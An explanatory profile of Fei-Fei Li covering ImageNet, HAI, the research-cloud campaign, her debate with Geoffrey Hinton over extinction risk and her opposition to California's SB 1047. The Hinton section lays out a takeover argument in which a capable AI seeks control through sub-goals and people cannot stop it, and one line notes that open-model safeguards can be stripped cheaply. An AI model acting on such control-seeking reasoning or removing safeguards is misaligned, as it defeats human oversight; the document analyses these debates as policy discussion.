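# Fei-Fei Li on human-centered AI, extinction risk and frontier AI policy

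## From ImageNet to human-centered AI, 2006–2019

Fei-Fei Li is a Chinese-born American computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labeled photographs that helped start the current boom in artificial intelligence. She has been executive vice president and chief scientist of the chipmaker AMD since November 16, 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*). Stanford HAI's profile, *Fei-Fei Li*, lists her as the founding director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Legislators listen to her largely because she helped build the technology they are trying to regulate. She testified to the US House of Representatives in 2018 and briefed the UN Security Council in 2024. She argues that AI should augment people, that policy should rest on scientific evidence, and that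 talk of human extinction draws attention away from existing harms.

Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model has open weights when its developer releases the learned parameters, so that others can run and modify it.

### The bet on data

Li finished her doctorate at Caltech in 2005 and took her first teaching job at the University of Illinois. Researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, were then competing mostly over algorithms. Many of their programs used hand-designed templates to capture the essential features of, say, a dog, but these worked poorly given the variety of real dogs. As Li and Krishna (2022) recount in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, Li suspected in 2006 that even the best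 algorithm would generalize poorly if the examples it learned from didn't reflect the real world. The most popular dataset at the time covered twenty kinds of object.

To gauge how many categories of object might be enough, Li looked to the psychologist Irving Biederman, who estimated in 1987 that people recognize roughly 30,000, though there was no guarantee that a machine would benefit from the same number. She took the list of categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups nouns into sets of synonyms and nests them, so that "dog" sits under "mammal". Schwarz (2025), in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, reports that Li moved to Princeton in January 2007 and had the office next to Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had worked on WordNet for twenty years. Other colleagues were less enthusiastic. "Prestige comes from building models," Olga Russakovsky,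 who later joined the project as a graduate student, told Schwarz, adding that most people wondered why anyone would find a dataset intellectually interesting. Li also applied for federal grants but did not receive them.

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami et al., 2019) describes how the ImageNet team collected images. The team took a category from WordNet and searched for it on several image search engines, using several languages and expanded phrases because a plain search for "German shepherd" returns mostly neat, centered portraits. Only about 10% of the search results were accurate, so people then had to remove the rest.

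Labor was therefore the bottleneck. Li first considered paying undergraduates $10 an hour but calculated that they would need 90 years. A graduate student then told her about Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for small payments. Each worker saw one category, its definition and a set of candidate photographs, and clicked on every photograph that matched. The team kept an image once enough workers agreed on it, and required more agreement for categories that were harder to judge. By Li and Krishna's count, about 50,000 workers from 167 countries took part.

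The finished dataset held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, or about 650 images per category, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It fell short of Biederman's number and of the roughly 1,000 images per category that Li had wanted, but it had about a thousand times as many categories as the dataset everyone else was using.

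From 2010 Li's team ran a yearly contest on 1,000 of the categories, which it picked so that none contained another. Every entrant got the same labeled photographs to learn from and then had to label new ones. A program could offer five guesses per photograph, and the organizers counted an error only when all five missed. They called this the top-5 error. The allowance is reasonable, because a photograph with one official label often shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give these results for teams that used only the contest's own training data:

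| Year | Best team | Top-5 error | Next best team's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC Labs and university partners | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | 7.3% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the 2012 Toronto entry, now called AlexNet. It was a convolutional neural network, a program that learns visual features from examples, layer by layer, instead of using hand-made ones. A version also trained on extra ImageNet pictures cut the error to 15.3%, compared with the runner-up's 26.2%. Li and Krishna write that AlexNet's accuracy was 41 percent higher than the runner-up's, but that figure is roughly the relative reduction in errors. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 84.7%, still an enormous jump for a field that had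 gained 2.4 points the year before.

This mostly proved Li's bet right, but popular accounts tend to skip a qualification. Toronto's rivals had the same training data, so the data cannot explain why Toronto beat them by ten points. It can explain why neural networks, which had been around for decades and had fallen out of favor, won only in 2012, when they finally had enough examples to learn from. Hardware mattered too. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* argues that AlexNet also depended on CUDA, the platform that let researchers use Nvidia's graphics chips for other kinds of computing. So a shortage of data was holding vision research back, but it goes too far to say that data and not algorithms was the obstacle. Li and Krishna themselves describe work on data and algorithms as compatible.

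Other researchers quickly adopted convolutional networks, which the vast majority of teams used in the 2013 contest. That contest attracted 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined.

### The people in the pictures

The contest's 1,000 categories included only three kinds of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full ImageNet had 2,832 person categories, covering about 8% of its images, and most of the problems were in those categories. In 2019 Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, and the artist Trevor Paglen publicly examined them. In *Excavating AI*, they describe a photograph of a woman smiling in a bikini labeled with a string of sexual insults, and one of a young man with a beer labeled "alcoholic" and its synonyms. They also released an online tool, ImageNet Roulette, that applied the person categories to photographs visitors uploaded.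 In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen (2020) calls the tool a provocation and says that classifying people in this way is "unscientific at best, and deeply harmful at worst".

Smithsonian Magazine reported that shortly after the tool went viral, the ImageNet team announced it would remove 600,000 images, more than half of the dataset's photographs of people. Public criticism was probably only part of the reason, since the team had begun filtering the person categories before the tool appeared.

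Yang and colleagues, including Li, traced the problem to the vocabulary. WordNet dates from the last century and contains slurs, and the 2009 team had removed only entries whose definitions explicitly called them offensive or derogatory. Ten years later, twelve graduate students read all 2,832 labels. They flagged those that were offensive in themselves and those that could offend if misapplied, such as labels for a religion or a sexual orientation. The team planned to delete the 1,593 flagged labels and their 600,040 images.

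Online workers then rated the remaining 1,239 labels from 1 to 5 on how easily each calls up a mental image. Only 158 scored 4 or more. The researchers advised against training models on the other 1,081 but did not delete them. In 2021 the team removed 2,702 of the 2,832 person categories, leaving 130.

Labels that can't be pictured cause a less obvious problem than slurs do. Nobody can see from a photograph that a man is a philanthropist or that a woman is Bahamian. A search for Bahamians will still return pictures, usually of people in traditional costume, and workers will tend to approve them. A model trained on those pictures learns to associate the label with the costume. The workers' ratings of how easily a label can be pictured are at best a rough guide to this problem. Workers gave "daughter" a perfect 5, presumably because daughters are easy to imagine, though nothing in a photograph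 shows that a woman is one.

In The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removals as a first step but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" could fix the problem. Yang and colleagues shared some of this doubt. They wrote that a "safe" label is only one that is not offensive, and that inferring it from someone's appearance may still be impossible, useless or unethical. They even wondered whether "bridegroom" belongs in the dataset. The two sides still disputed whether anyone should build such categories for people at all, a question that filtering could not settle. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) acknowledge that the categories have since changed but still refer in their subtitle to "the limits of automated essentialism". Li accepted much of the criticism. She and Krishna wrote that the concerns were valid and that the team had not been "sufficiently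 attuned" to them at the start.

Deleting labels did not protect bystanders who appeared in photos labeled for something else, such as a chair or a dog. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), again including Li, searched the contest's 1,431,093 images for faces, first with Amazon's face detector and then with human checkers. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 of the images (17%). They then trained a range of standard networks on either the original images or versions with blurred faces, and tested each network on images of the same kind. Blurring reduced top-5 accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average, and never by more than 0.7. Covering the faces completely reduced it by 0.7 points on average. Networks trained on blurred images also did about as well as the others when the researchers retrained them for four different tasks.

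Faces had contributed almost nothing to object recognition, so hiding them reduced accuracy only slightly. The same study warns that blurring does not formally guarantee privacy, because people and machines can sometimes still identify a person from height or clothing.

### Google Cloud and Project Maven

From January 2017 to September 2018, Li spent a sabbatical at Google as a vice president and as chief scientist for AI and machine learning at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power. Her group worked on products such as AutoML, which let firms without AI specialists build their own models. In September 2017, Google won a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon program to interpret drone footage with AI. Employees protested when they found out. Google told them its role was for "non-offensive purposes", and in June 2018 it said it would not renew the contract.

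Shortly before that decision, *The New York Times* published internal emails about the deal. Gioino quotes both the emails and Li's statement to the newspaper. In the emails, Li backed the contract but worried about the announcement. "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI," she wrote, adding that weaponized AI was among the most sensitive topics in the field, if not the most. In the statement, she said it was deeply against her principles to work on "any project that I think is to weaponize AI".

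The emails show that she supported the contract and wanted the public to hear as little as possible about its use of AI, her own specialty. They don't show that she regarded Maven as a weapons project, or that she had the final say over it. Her statement is strictly compatible with the emails, because the words "that I think" leave it to her to judge what counts as a weapons project, and she doesn't say whether Maven did. Someone who believed that sorting drone footage is very different from firing a missile could have written both the emails and the statement.

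On that reading, Li did not flatly contradict herself. But she foresaw that people would connect the project with weapons, and in the emails she advised keeping AI out of the announcement instead of explaining why they would be wrong. It is fair to question that choice in anyone who asks the public to trust how experts handle AI. By late 2026 she was calling it unrealistic to expect AI to stay out of war.

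### Three goals and a hospital ward

In March 2018, while she was still at Google and before the emails came out, Li gave her program a name. In *How to Make A.I. That's Good for People*, an essay for *The New York Times*, she called it human-centered AI and set three goals, which readers often call its pillars:

- AI should reflect more of the depth of human intelligence, which requires computer scientists to work with people in other fields who study the mind.
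- It should enhance people and not replace them, for example by taking over the repetitive or dangerous parts of a job.
- Concern for its effects on people should guide its development at each step. Li conceded here that no amount of ingenuity will remove the threat to jobs entirely.

Li presented the same ideas to the House science committee on June 26, 2018, less than a month after Google gave up Maven. Greg Brockman of OpenAI testified at the same hearing. Li said there is nothing artificial about artificial intelligence, since people inspire it, create it and feel its effects. She warned that without guidance it could widen the wealth gap and reinforce old biases. Policymakers already knew how to discuss social harms like these, and she has kept them at the center of her case ever since.

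This is fairly clear as a research program but much less clear as a standard for judging a particular product, because the goals can conflict and Li gave no rule for what to do when they do. Maven, for example, used software to pick out vehicles in drone footage. This helps analysts who would otherwise stare at a screen all day, so it does well on the goal of enhancing people, but it could also lead to harm for whoever is driving the vehicle.

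Her own medical research shows the same tension in a more benign setting. Li has worked for years with Arnold Milstein, a professor at Stanford's medical school, on what they call ambient intelligence, which uses sensors and software to interpret what is happening in a room. One of their first targets was hand washing. Infections that patients catch in the hospital are common and often preventable, and hospitals usually check whether staff clean their hands by having someone watch them. In *Towards Vision-Based Smart Hospitals* (2017), Albert Haque, Li, Milstein and colleagues instead tried depth sensors, which measure the distance to each point in view and don't record an ordinary picture of anyone's face. The software finds people in the sensor data, follows them around the ward, and judges whether each one used the hand sanitizer dispenser. In their tests, the system outperformed both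 covert human observers and systems that only register who is standing near a dispenser.

The system is a strong example of augmentation because it replaces no nurse and takes over a tedious job that people do badly. But it also monitors people continuously. Leaving out faces helps protect their privacy, but the limits of blurring in ImageNet are more serious here, because a hospital knows who is on shift and may be able to identify someone from height, gait and the time of day. Engineers can remove more detail, down to a crude outline of the body, but at some point the software will no longer be able to tell washing from reaching.

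Even if a sensor were perfectly anonymous, the hospital would still have to decide how to use the results. The same hardware can produce ward-level averages, which can help staff improve, or a record of each nurse's lapses, which is a tool for discipline. Patients are in an even weaker position, since someone in intensive care can hardly choose another room. Li's goals at least draw attention to these questions early, but the answers have to come from consent rules, limits on how long a hospital keeps the data, and decisions about who may see it.

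### The founding of HAI

Li returned to Stanford in the fall of 2018, and in March 2019 the university launched HAI with her and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former provost, as directors. The institute aimed to put the three goals into practice by bringing medicine, law, the social sciences and the humanities into AI research, and by advising governments.

HAI drew criticism within days of its launch. It had declared that the creators and designers of AI must be broadly representative of humanity, but Chad Loder, a cybersecurity executive, pointed out that none of the 121 faculty members on its website was Black. The objection bore directly on the institute's mission, because a group that is supposed to anticipate AI's effects on people will miss some of them if it draws its members too narrowly, as the builders of ImageNet had missed what was wrong with their labels.

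Li was almost certainly aware of the problem. In 2015 she and Russakovsky had started a summer camp at Stanford to teach AI to ninth-grade girls. In 2017 they turned it into AI4ALL, a nonprofit that works to bring underrepresented groups into the field. By the end of 2018, AI4ALL had added programs at five more universities.

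## Public research and the dispute over extinction risk, 2019–mid-2024

HAI's first big campaign in Washington began in 2019, when Li and Etchemendy proposed that the US government pay for computing power that academic researchers could share. They made the case in March 2020 in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource*, writing that training the best models took so much computing power and data that only a handful of companies could afford it. Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train one chatbot, Meena. Companies or government agencies controlled most of the large datasets, and professors struggled to get access to them.

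By Li's figures, the cost of a leading model then rose quickly. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, she cited an estimate in *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI* that training it had taken $5 million to $10 million of computing, and said no US university had ready access to that much. She added that the shortage was speeding up the drain of talent from universities to companies. In November 2023, in MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says*, she put the cost of one large model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

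This limits some kinds of university research on frontier models more than others. Anyone can question a company's model through its public interface and score the answers, and Stanford researchers were already building such tests. But without the company's help, university researchers can't inspect the training data or retrain the model with one thing changed to find out why it behaves as it does. Retraining of this kind is an ordinary scientific experiment, but it costs millions of dollars.

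Open-weight models fill part of the gap. Coconote's *Insights from Radical AI Founders Event* is a machine transcript of Li's public conversation in October 2023 with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the builders of AlexNet. When a graduate student working on AI for agriculture asked how to manage without a company's resources, Hinton suggested fine-tuning an open model, which takes far less computing than building one. Li called this "a very pragmatic answer for now" and resumed arguing for a national research cloud. Her claim holds well for building frontier models and for experiments on how they are trained, but it is weaker for testing finished models.

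### From research cloud to NAIRR

HAI recruited the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to sign a letter to the President and Congress, but held it back when the pandemic began. AWS, Google and Mozilla also supported the idea, backing a bill to create a task force that would plan the cloud (VentureBeat, *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress*, 2020). AWS and Google sell cloud computing, so they could expect some of the business.

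Congress created the task force in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the project became the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR. The task force's twelve members, including Li, came in equal numbers from academia, government and private organizations, and started work in June 2021. The NAIRR Task Force published its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023.

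Under the plan, federal agencies would choose and pay the suppliers of computing and data. An independent operating body would run a single portal through which researchers, students and small businesses applied for access, but it would not have to run all the hardware. Users would work either in an open zone for ordinary science or in a secure zone for legally protected data. An ethics board would help develop criteria for vetting how proposed research might affect privacy and civil rights.

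The Task Force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would go to resources, in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years to keep the equipment up to date. Running the operating body would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year. The total averages about $430 million a year, less than half the low end of the $1 billion to $10 billion a year Li had proposed.

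Congress did not pass the law the plan called for. Instead, the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024 with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Task Force had included a pilot as an option. According to GovExec (2026), the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of the agency's research infrastructure. In September 2026 the NSF funded an operations center led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts the award at $35 million over five years and says the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. NAIRR still has no permanent status in law, although MeriTalk reports that earlier in 2026 a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill that would grant it.

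Li's idea survived at a much smaller scale. The new center gets $7 million a year for roughly the job that the Task Force had estimated would cost $55 million or more. In August 2026 the NSF also announced $100 million for state and regional computing hubs that will connect to NAIRR. Together the two programs come to about 5% of the 2023 budget, not counting the resources that companies and other agencies contribute.

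Even the full plan would not have put universities at the frontier. At the price Li gave in 2023, one $750 million round would have paid for only a few large models. NAIRR is much better suited to helping hundreds of teams with modest needs, which is what the pilot did. It is also somewhat awkward to rely on OpenAI and Microsoft for the means to study AI independently of such companies.

In June 2026, Li told Scientific American that computing, data and talent were still "rapidly being concentrated in private sectors". She called the resulting innovation "a great thing" and American science the healthiest in the world, but said the concentration was unsustainable in the long term because basic research trains the people and produces the knowledge that later technology depends on.

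### What Li asked of Biden and the Senate

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave Li a larger audience. In June 2023 she told President Biden that the United States was not prepared for what was coming and that the government needed a "moonshot mentality". That September she described the meeting in *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (Li, 2023), her written testimony to the Senate committee that oversees government operations.

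Much of that testimony concerned federal purchasing, which Li argued could shape responsible AI in a "more immediate and direct way than any future regulation" from that Congress. She said vendors should have to explain how their systems work, how they collected and labeled their data, what risks the systems pose, and how the government could test them against its own standards. She also praised a law that provides AI training for procurement officials, for which HAI had built a course.

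Government purchasing rules are a practical way to set AI standards when the legislature is deadlocked. An agency can refuse to sign a contract, and one that uses AI to look for Medicare fraud has good reason to ask where the training data came from. But the rules apply only to companies that want to sell to the government, and only to the products they sell to it, so they would do little about a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use.

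Li then asked for funding through the CREATE AI Act, the bill to establish NAIRR, and for national laboratories to work on the hardest problems. To show how far academia had fallen behind, she said that of 32 significant "industry breakthroughs" the year before, only three came from academia and none from government labs. The wording is confusing, since an academic breakthrough is not an industry one. She was citing HAI's own annual AI Index, and probably meant that 32 came from industry and three from academia. She also had an interest in the outcome, because universities like hers would receive much of the funding.

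Li opened her testimony by warning about "wild claims" that AI would fix everything or that it would end the world through a biological or nuclear catastrophe. She said that she too loved a good science fiction story, but the harms she described to the senators were more immediate. Credit-scoring tools were less accurate for low-income and minority borrowers, whose records contain less data, and technology that prevents hospital infections could one day be used for surveillance.

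### Hinton's argument and Li's two buckets

Three weeks later, on October 4, 2023, Li met the best-known advocate of the opposite emphasis on a stage in Toronto. Hinton had left Google that spring and had been warning that AI might wipe out humanity. His reasons, as he gave them that day, form a chain:

1. Many copies of one model can each learn from different data and then pool what they learned by sharing trillions of numbers. People pass knowledge on in sentences, which carry a few hundred bits each. Machines will therefore come to know far more than people do.
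2. To be useful, such a machine must be able to set itself sub-goals, as a traveler to Europe first has to get to the airport.
3. More control helps with almost any goal, so the machine will tend to seek control.
4. If something much more intelligent than people wants control, people won't be able to stop it.

Hinton cautioned that it was a time of huge uncertainty and that "you shouldn't take anything I say too seriously". He also thought that, because evolution did not make these systems nasty and competitive, their makers might find a way to stop them from ever wanting control.

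Li answered by separating extinction from the other dangers Hinton had listed, which she called catastrophic. These were job losses, disinformation and weapons, as well as bias, which Hinton admitted he had forgotten. She then added one of her own, the growing imbalance of power between companies and the public sector. In AI policy, "catastrophic risk" often means mass casualties, but Li uses "catastrophic" for the social harms that she wants governments to deal with first.

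Her memoir, *The Worlds I See*, came out a month later. It follows her path from a poor immigrant family to the center of AI research, and Stanford HAI summed up its message as AI being "a responsibility worth our optimism". Hinton had endorsed the book, praising its "clear-eyed account" of AI's potential and danger. In interviews around its publication and over the following months, Li made three claims against putting extinction first, each of which can be judged separately.

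### Harms that are already here

Li most often argued that other AI risks were more urgent than extinction. Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*, a notice of her interview with *The Guardian* that November, quotes her as saying she was "more concerned about the risks that are here and now". Asked on the radio program Science Friday whether AI was an existential threat, she called the question a worthy topic for scholars but said the "more urgent and pressing risks" were social ones, such as disinformation, job changes, bias and invasions of privacy.

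This claim about priorities is compatible with almost any estimate of the chance of extinction. Hinton largely accepted it, telling the Toronto audience that he agreed with Li that the catastrophic risks were more urgent, and that 2024, a US election year, was especially urgent. They also agreed on the need to limit AI weapons, and both were encouraged by the young researchers moving into safety and ethics.

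Li and Hinton's agreement on urgency doesn't settle whether extinction risk needs work now. A problem that arrives later may still need early work if the solution takes a long time, and Hinton thought nobody yet knew how to keep a more intelligent machine from seeking control. Li's position also depends on attention being scarce, so that a senator who worries about extinction has less time for biased credit scores. That may be true, but she offered no evidence for it in her testimony or in Toronto. Hinton expressed worry about unemployment, fake news and "battle robots" in the same answer as extinction.

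### A physical system among people

On the question of probability, Li told Hinton that machines do not act alone, because "humans are in this messy process". She compared AI to nuclear weapons, which require uranium or plutonium, engineering and talent as well as a theory of fission, and said each requirement gives society a chance to step in. In the spring of 2024 she expressed the underlying view in a sentence that became the title of Issues in Science and Technology's *AI is a tool, and its values are human values* (2024). That September, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI* (2024), she objected that hyperbole about existential harm ignores that AI is a physical system, housed in data centers and tied to human society.

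Hinton had said earlier in the conversation that a model is in a sense immortal, because once its parameters are stored it can run again on other hardware. This weakens the comparison, since a trained model is a file and therefore harder to track than uranium, which is scarce and leaves traces. The comparison does hold for training, which for a frontier model takes a large building full of specialized chips that a government could find and inspect. It also has an implication that Li did not dwell on. Nuclear weapons have so far not destroyed civilization partly because governments made preventing that a serious matter of policy, with treaties and inspectors, rather than waiting for it to happen.

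Li disputed the assumption that people would stand by while Hinton's scenario played out, but she did not say which step in it was wrong. "We have a fighting chance, more than a fighting chance," she said, because society would put up guardrails and work together. The main question between them is whether people will notice the danger and agree on what to do while they are still in control. Li's answer rests on faith in human institutions, which she admitted were fragile, and Hinton's on a guess about how capable the machines will become. Neither put a number on the risk that day. Later that month, in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, Hinton was blunter: "My guess is that they will take over."

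The danger can also come from human institutions. In a public conversation at Stanford in April 2019, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told Li that anyone with enough biological knowledge, computing power and data could "hack" human beings, meaning understand and manipulate them better than they understand themselves. Li responded by pointing to HAI's program of bringing ethicists, lawyers and social scientists into AI research. Harari's scenario doesn't require a machine with its own goals, so keeping AI under human control would not prevent it. A government that used AI this way might be very hard to remove.

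### "Blown out of control"

By May 2024 Li was speaking more sharply. Quartz's *The 'godmother of AI' says stop worrying about an AI apocalypse* reported that she told a Bloomberg technology conference she worried about "the overhyping of human extinction risk" and thought it was "blown out of control". She said the idea "belongs to the world of sci-fi". There was nothing wrong with pondering it, she said, but disinformation, shifts in the labor market and privacy affected real people's lives.

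This mixes the two kinds of claim. A real but small danger can be overhyped if it gets more attention than it deserves, but calling a risk science fiction is a claim that it is very unlikely. To support that claim, Li would need an argument against Hinton's chain or an estimate of her own, and she had offered neither. The remark is also hard to reconcile with what she said in Toronto, where she spoke of having a fighting chance against the risk and told Hinton that she didn't disagree that extinction was "something we need to be thinking about".

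When Li called extinction an interesting thought process for academics and think tanks, Hinton replied that he had thought so too for many years, because he had believed it was a long way off. He changed his mind after seeing how efficiently digital models share what they learn. Other AI researchers held views closer to Li's. Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the 2017 paper behind today's language models and head of the AI company Cohere, told the Ottawa Business Journal that he respectfully disagreed with those who put doomsday first.

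Li concluded that governments should regulate AI "where rubber meets the road", when it reaches people as a product in medicine, finance or transport, and should update the existing rules for those fields before creating new ones. That preference later led her to oppose SB 1047, the California bill aimed at the frontier models themselves.

### Whether language models can feel

At the end of the Toronto conversation, the moderator asked whether machines now had understanding and intelligence. Hinton said yes, and Li apparently said no. Hinton's evidence included a puzzle he had given GPT-4, in which the rooms in a house are white, yellow or blue, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised painting only the blue rooms and explained why. Hinton admitted that a small change in wording, such as replacing "fades" with "changes", could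 make it fail.

Li and Etchemendy addressed the related question of whether AI is sentient in *No, Today’s AI Isn’t Sentient. Here’s How We Know*, published in TIME on May 22, 2024. Sentience is the capacity for subjective experience, such as tasting an apple or feeling hungry. Some of their colleagues believed that language models were sentient because the models report having experiences and people accept such reports from one another.

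Li and Etchemendy reply that the evidence is very different in the two cases. When a person says "I'm hungry", we also know that the person has a body like ours that needs food, and perhaps that they haven't just eaten a large meal. With a language model, we have only the words. Without a body, it "is not even the kind of thing that can be hungry". They argue that a language model cannot be sentient because all sensations, from pain to falling in love, result from physiological states, which it lacks. When it produces "I am hungry", they say, it is completing a sequence of words with the most probable continuation, as it would be if a different prompt led it to write that the moon is made of green cheese.

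The part about testimony is convincing. A system trained on billions of human sentences will talk about hunger whether or not it feels anything, so its claim to be hungry tells us very little.

The general conclusion is much harder to defend. A model's inability to feel hunger doesn't show that it can't experience anything, and the argument depends on the premise that all sensation requires physiology, which the other side denies. Functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of, would say a machine might have experiences quite unlike ours. The toe example even helps them, since toe pain doesn't require a toe. People who have lost a leg often feel pain in the missing toes. Li and Etchemendy could answer that an amputee still has a living brain that once received signals from the toe. But then the brain's activity is what matters,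 and they would need to show that only living tissue can support the right kind of activity. Calling the model's output a probable completion doesn't show this, because it describes the output and not the process that produces it.

Li and Etchemendy connect sentience to extinction risk, writing that the most prominent position is that a sentient AI could develop hopes and desires that clash with ours. Hinton's argument in Toronto did not depend on sentience, so Li and Etchemendy could be right about sentience without weakening it. A chess program defends its king without feeling anything, and a machine could seek control in the same way, because control is useful for whatever task it has.

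## From opposing SB 1047 to the California Report and SB 53, 2024–2026

Li wanted governments to regulate AI products where people use them. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in February 2024, instead regulated how companies build frontier models. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million.

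The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human oversight, by conduct that would be a serious crime in a person. A developer had to:

- write a safety plan before training, follow it and publish a redacted copy;
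- be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control;
- test the model before release, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Most of these duties required reasonable care, a standard courts have long used in negligence cases. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop any violation. The heaviest fines, up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

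### Li's four objections

Li criticized SB 1047 in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (*Fortune*, August 6, 2024). Legislators amended the bill again before passing it at the end of the month, so some of her criticism applies to an earlier version.

Li first objected to the bill's liability rules. If someone misused a model, she wrote, the bill would hold the original developer liable too, and no developer can predict every use, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs". Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, replied in an open letter that the bill required no such prediction, only reasonable safeguards against a short list of extreme harms. Marcus is right about this, and the bill's $100 million threshold for training costs is far beyond what budding coders spend. But the bill was stricter when Li wrote. As Brookings' *Misrepresentations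 of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains, developers then had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, probably a higher standard, and the Attorney General could sue over careless practices before any harm was imminent. Even that version expressly did not require certainty.

Her second objection was that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else might delete. Marcus disagreed, as did Yoshua Bengio (2024) in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. Both pointed out that the rule applied only to models under the developer's control. Brookings is more forgiving of Li's objection. A June amendment had limited the rule this way for copies and modified versions, but not clearly for the original model, and legislators fixed the wording only after Li's essay appeared.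 She therefore had some reason to worry about the text, but less reason to worry about deletion, since a developer can't erase a file that someone else has downloaded.

The bill could still have made companies less willing to release weights. Brookings notes that people can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model was itself careless. For Li, fewer releases would be a serious loss, because students learn on open-weight models that their universities could never afford to build. Bengio, a lifelong supporter of open source, thought the loss was sometimes worth accepting because nobody can take back a release. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against its terms of service. In her essay, Li did not discuss what to do about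 a release that turns out to be a mistake.

Third, Li predicted a "death knell" for academic AI. She conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but said they would cross it if public investment grew. That was a distant prospect, since even the full NAIRR plan would have left universities well short of the frontier. The bill also applied only to individuals and nongovernmental organizations, so it would apparently have exempted government laboratories. Li didn't mention the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, though she had campaigned for something very similar for years. Universities had more to fear from companies releasing fewer open models.

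Li was most alarmed that the bill ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes, but Wiener had written it to address other dangers. Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that Wiener said other bills dealt with many of the harms his critics named. Newsom signed several bills on AI in elections and entertainment that September. Li did not mention biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure in her essay. Marcus complained that she offered no alternative for dealing with them, though she did offer to work with Wiener on a better bill. Her criticism that the threshold was arbitrary was stronger, since the cost of training is a crude measure of danger.

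### Who answers for a modified model

Suppose a company releases the weights of a covered model and another firm fine-tunes it, meaning that it trains the model further on new data. Most summaries of the bill put the dividing line at $10 million. In fact the second firm took on a developer's duties only if its fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and also used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. At the price where 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million, $10 million buys only a third of that amount:

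| Cost of fine-tuning | Operations it buys | Who has duties under the bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4 million | 4 × 10²⁴ | The original developer, for the original model |
| $15 million | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | The original developer, for both versions |
| $40 million | 4 × 10²⁵ | The second firm, for the new version |

The first row contains what looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, the bill's definition of a modified version leaves out fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million, although cheap modifications are the most common kind. The original developer would still have had obligations, because its safety plan had to cover the risks of later modifications to its model. If the second firm spent $4 million removing the safeguards and someone then used the result in an attack, a court would ask whether the original developer had taken reasonable care before releasing the weights.

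So Li was partly right. The original developer could have been held responsible for other developers' changes until those developers had spent about $30 million on them, or less as computing became cheaper. But it would have been liable for its own carelessness, not automatically for whatever they did.

### Congress and World Labs

Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, reports that Nancy Pelosi and her colleagues sided with Li, and that Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, but their obvious interest in doing so made a respected Stanford scientist a more useful ally. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support the bill's requirements, which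 is probably a better argument than any in Li's essay.

Li also had an interest in the bill, having co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was one of the bill's most vocal opponents. *Fortune*'s note about her mentioned neither the company nor the investor, and critics said that readers should have been told. Li does not appear to have answered them publicly.

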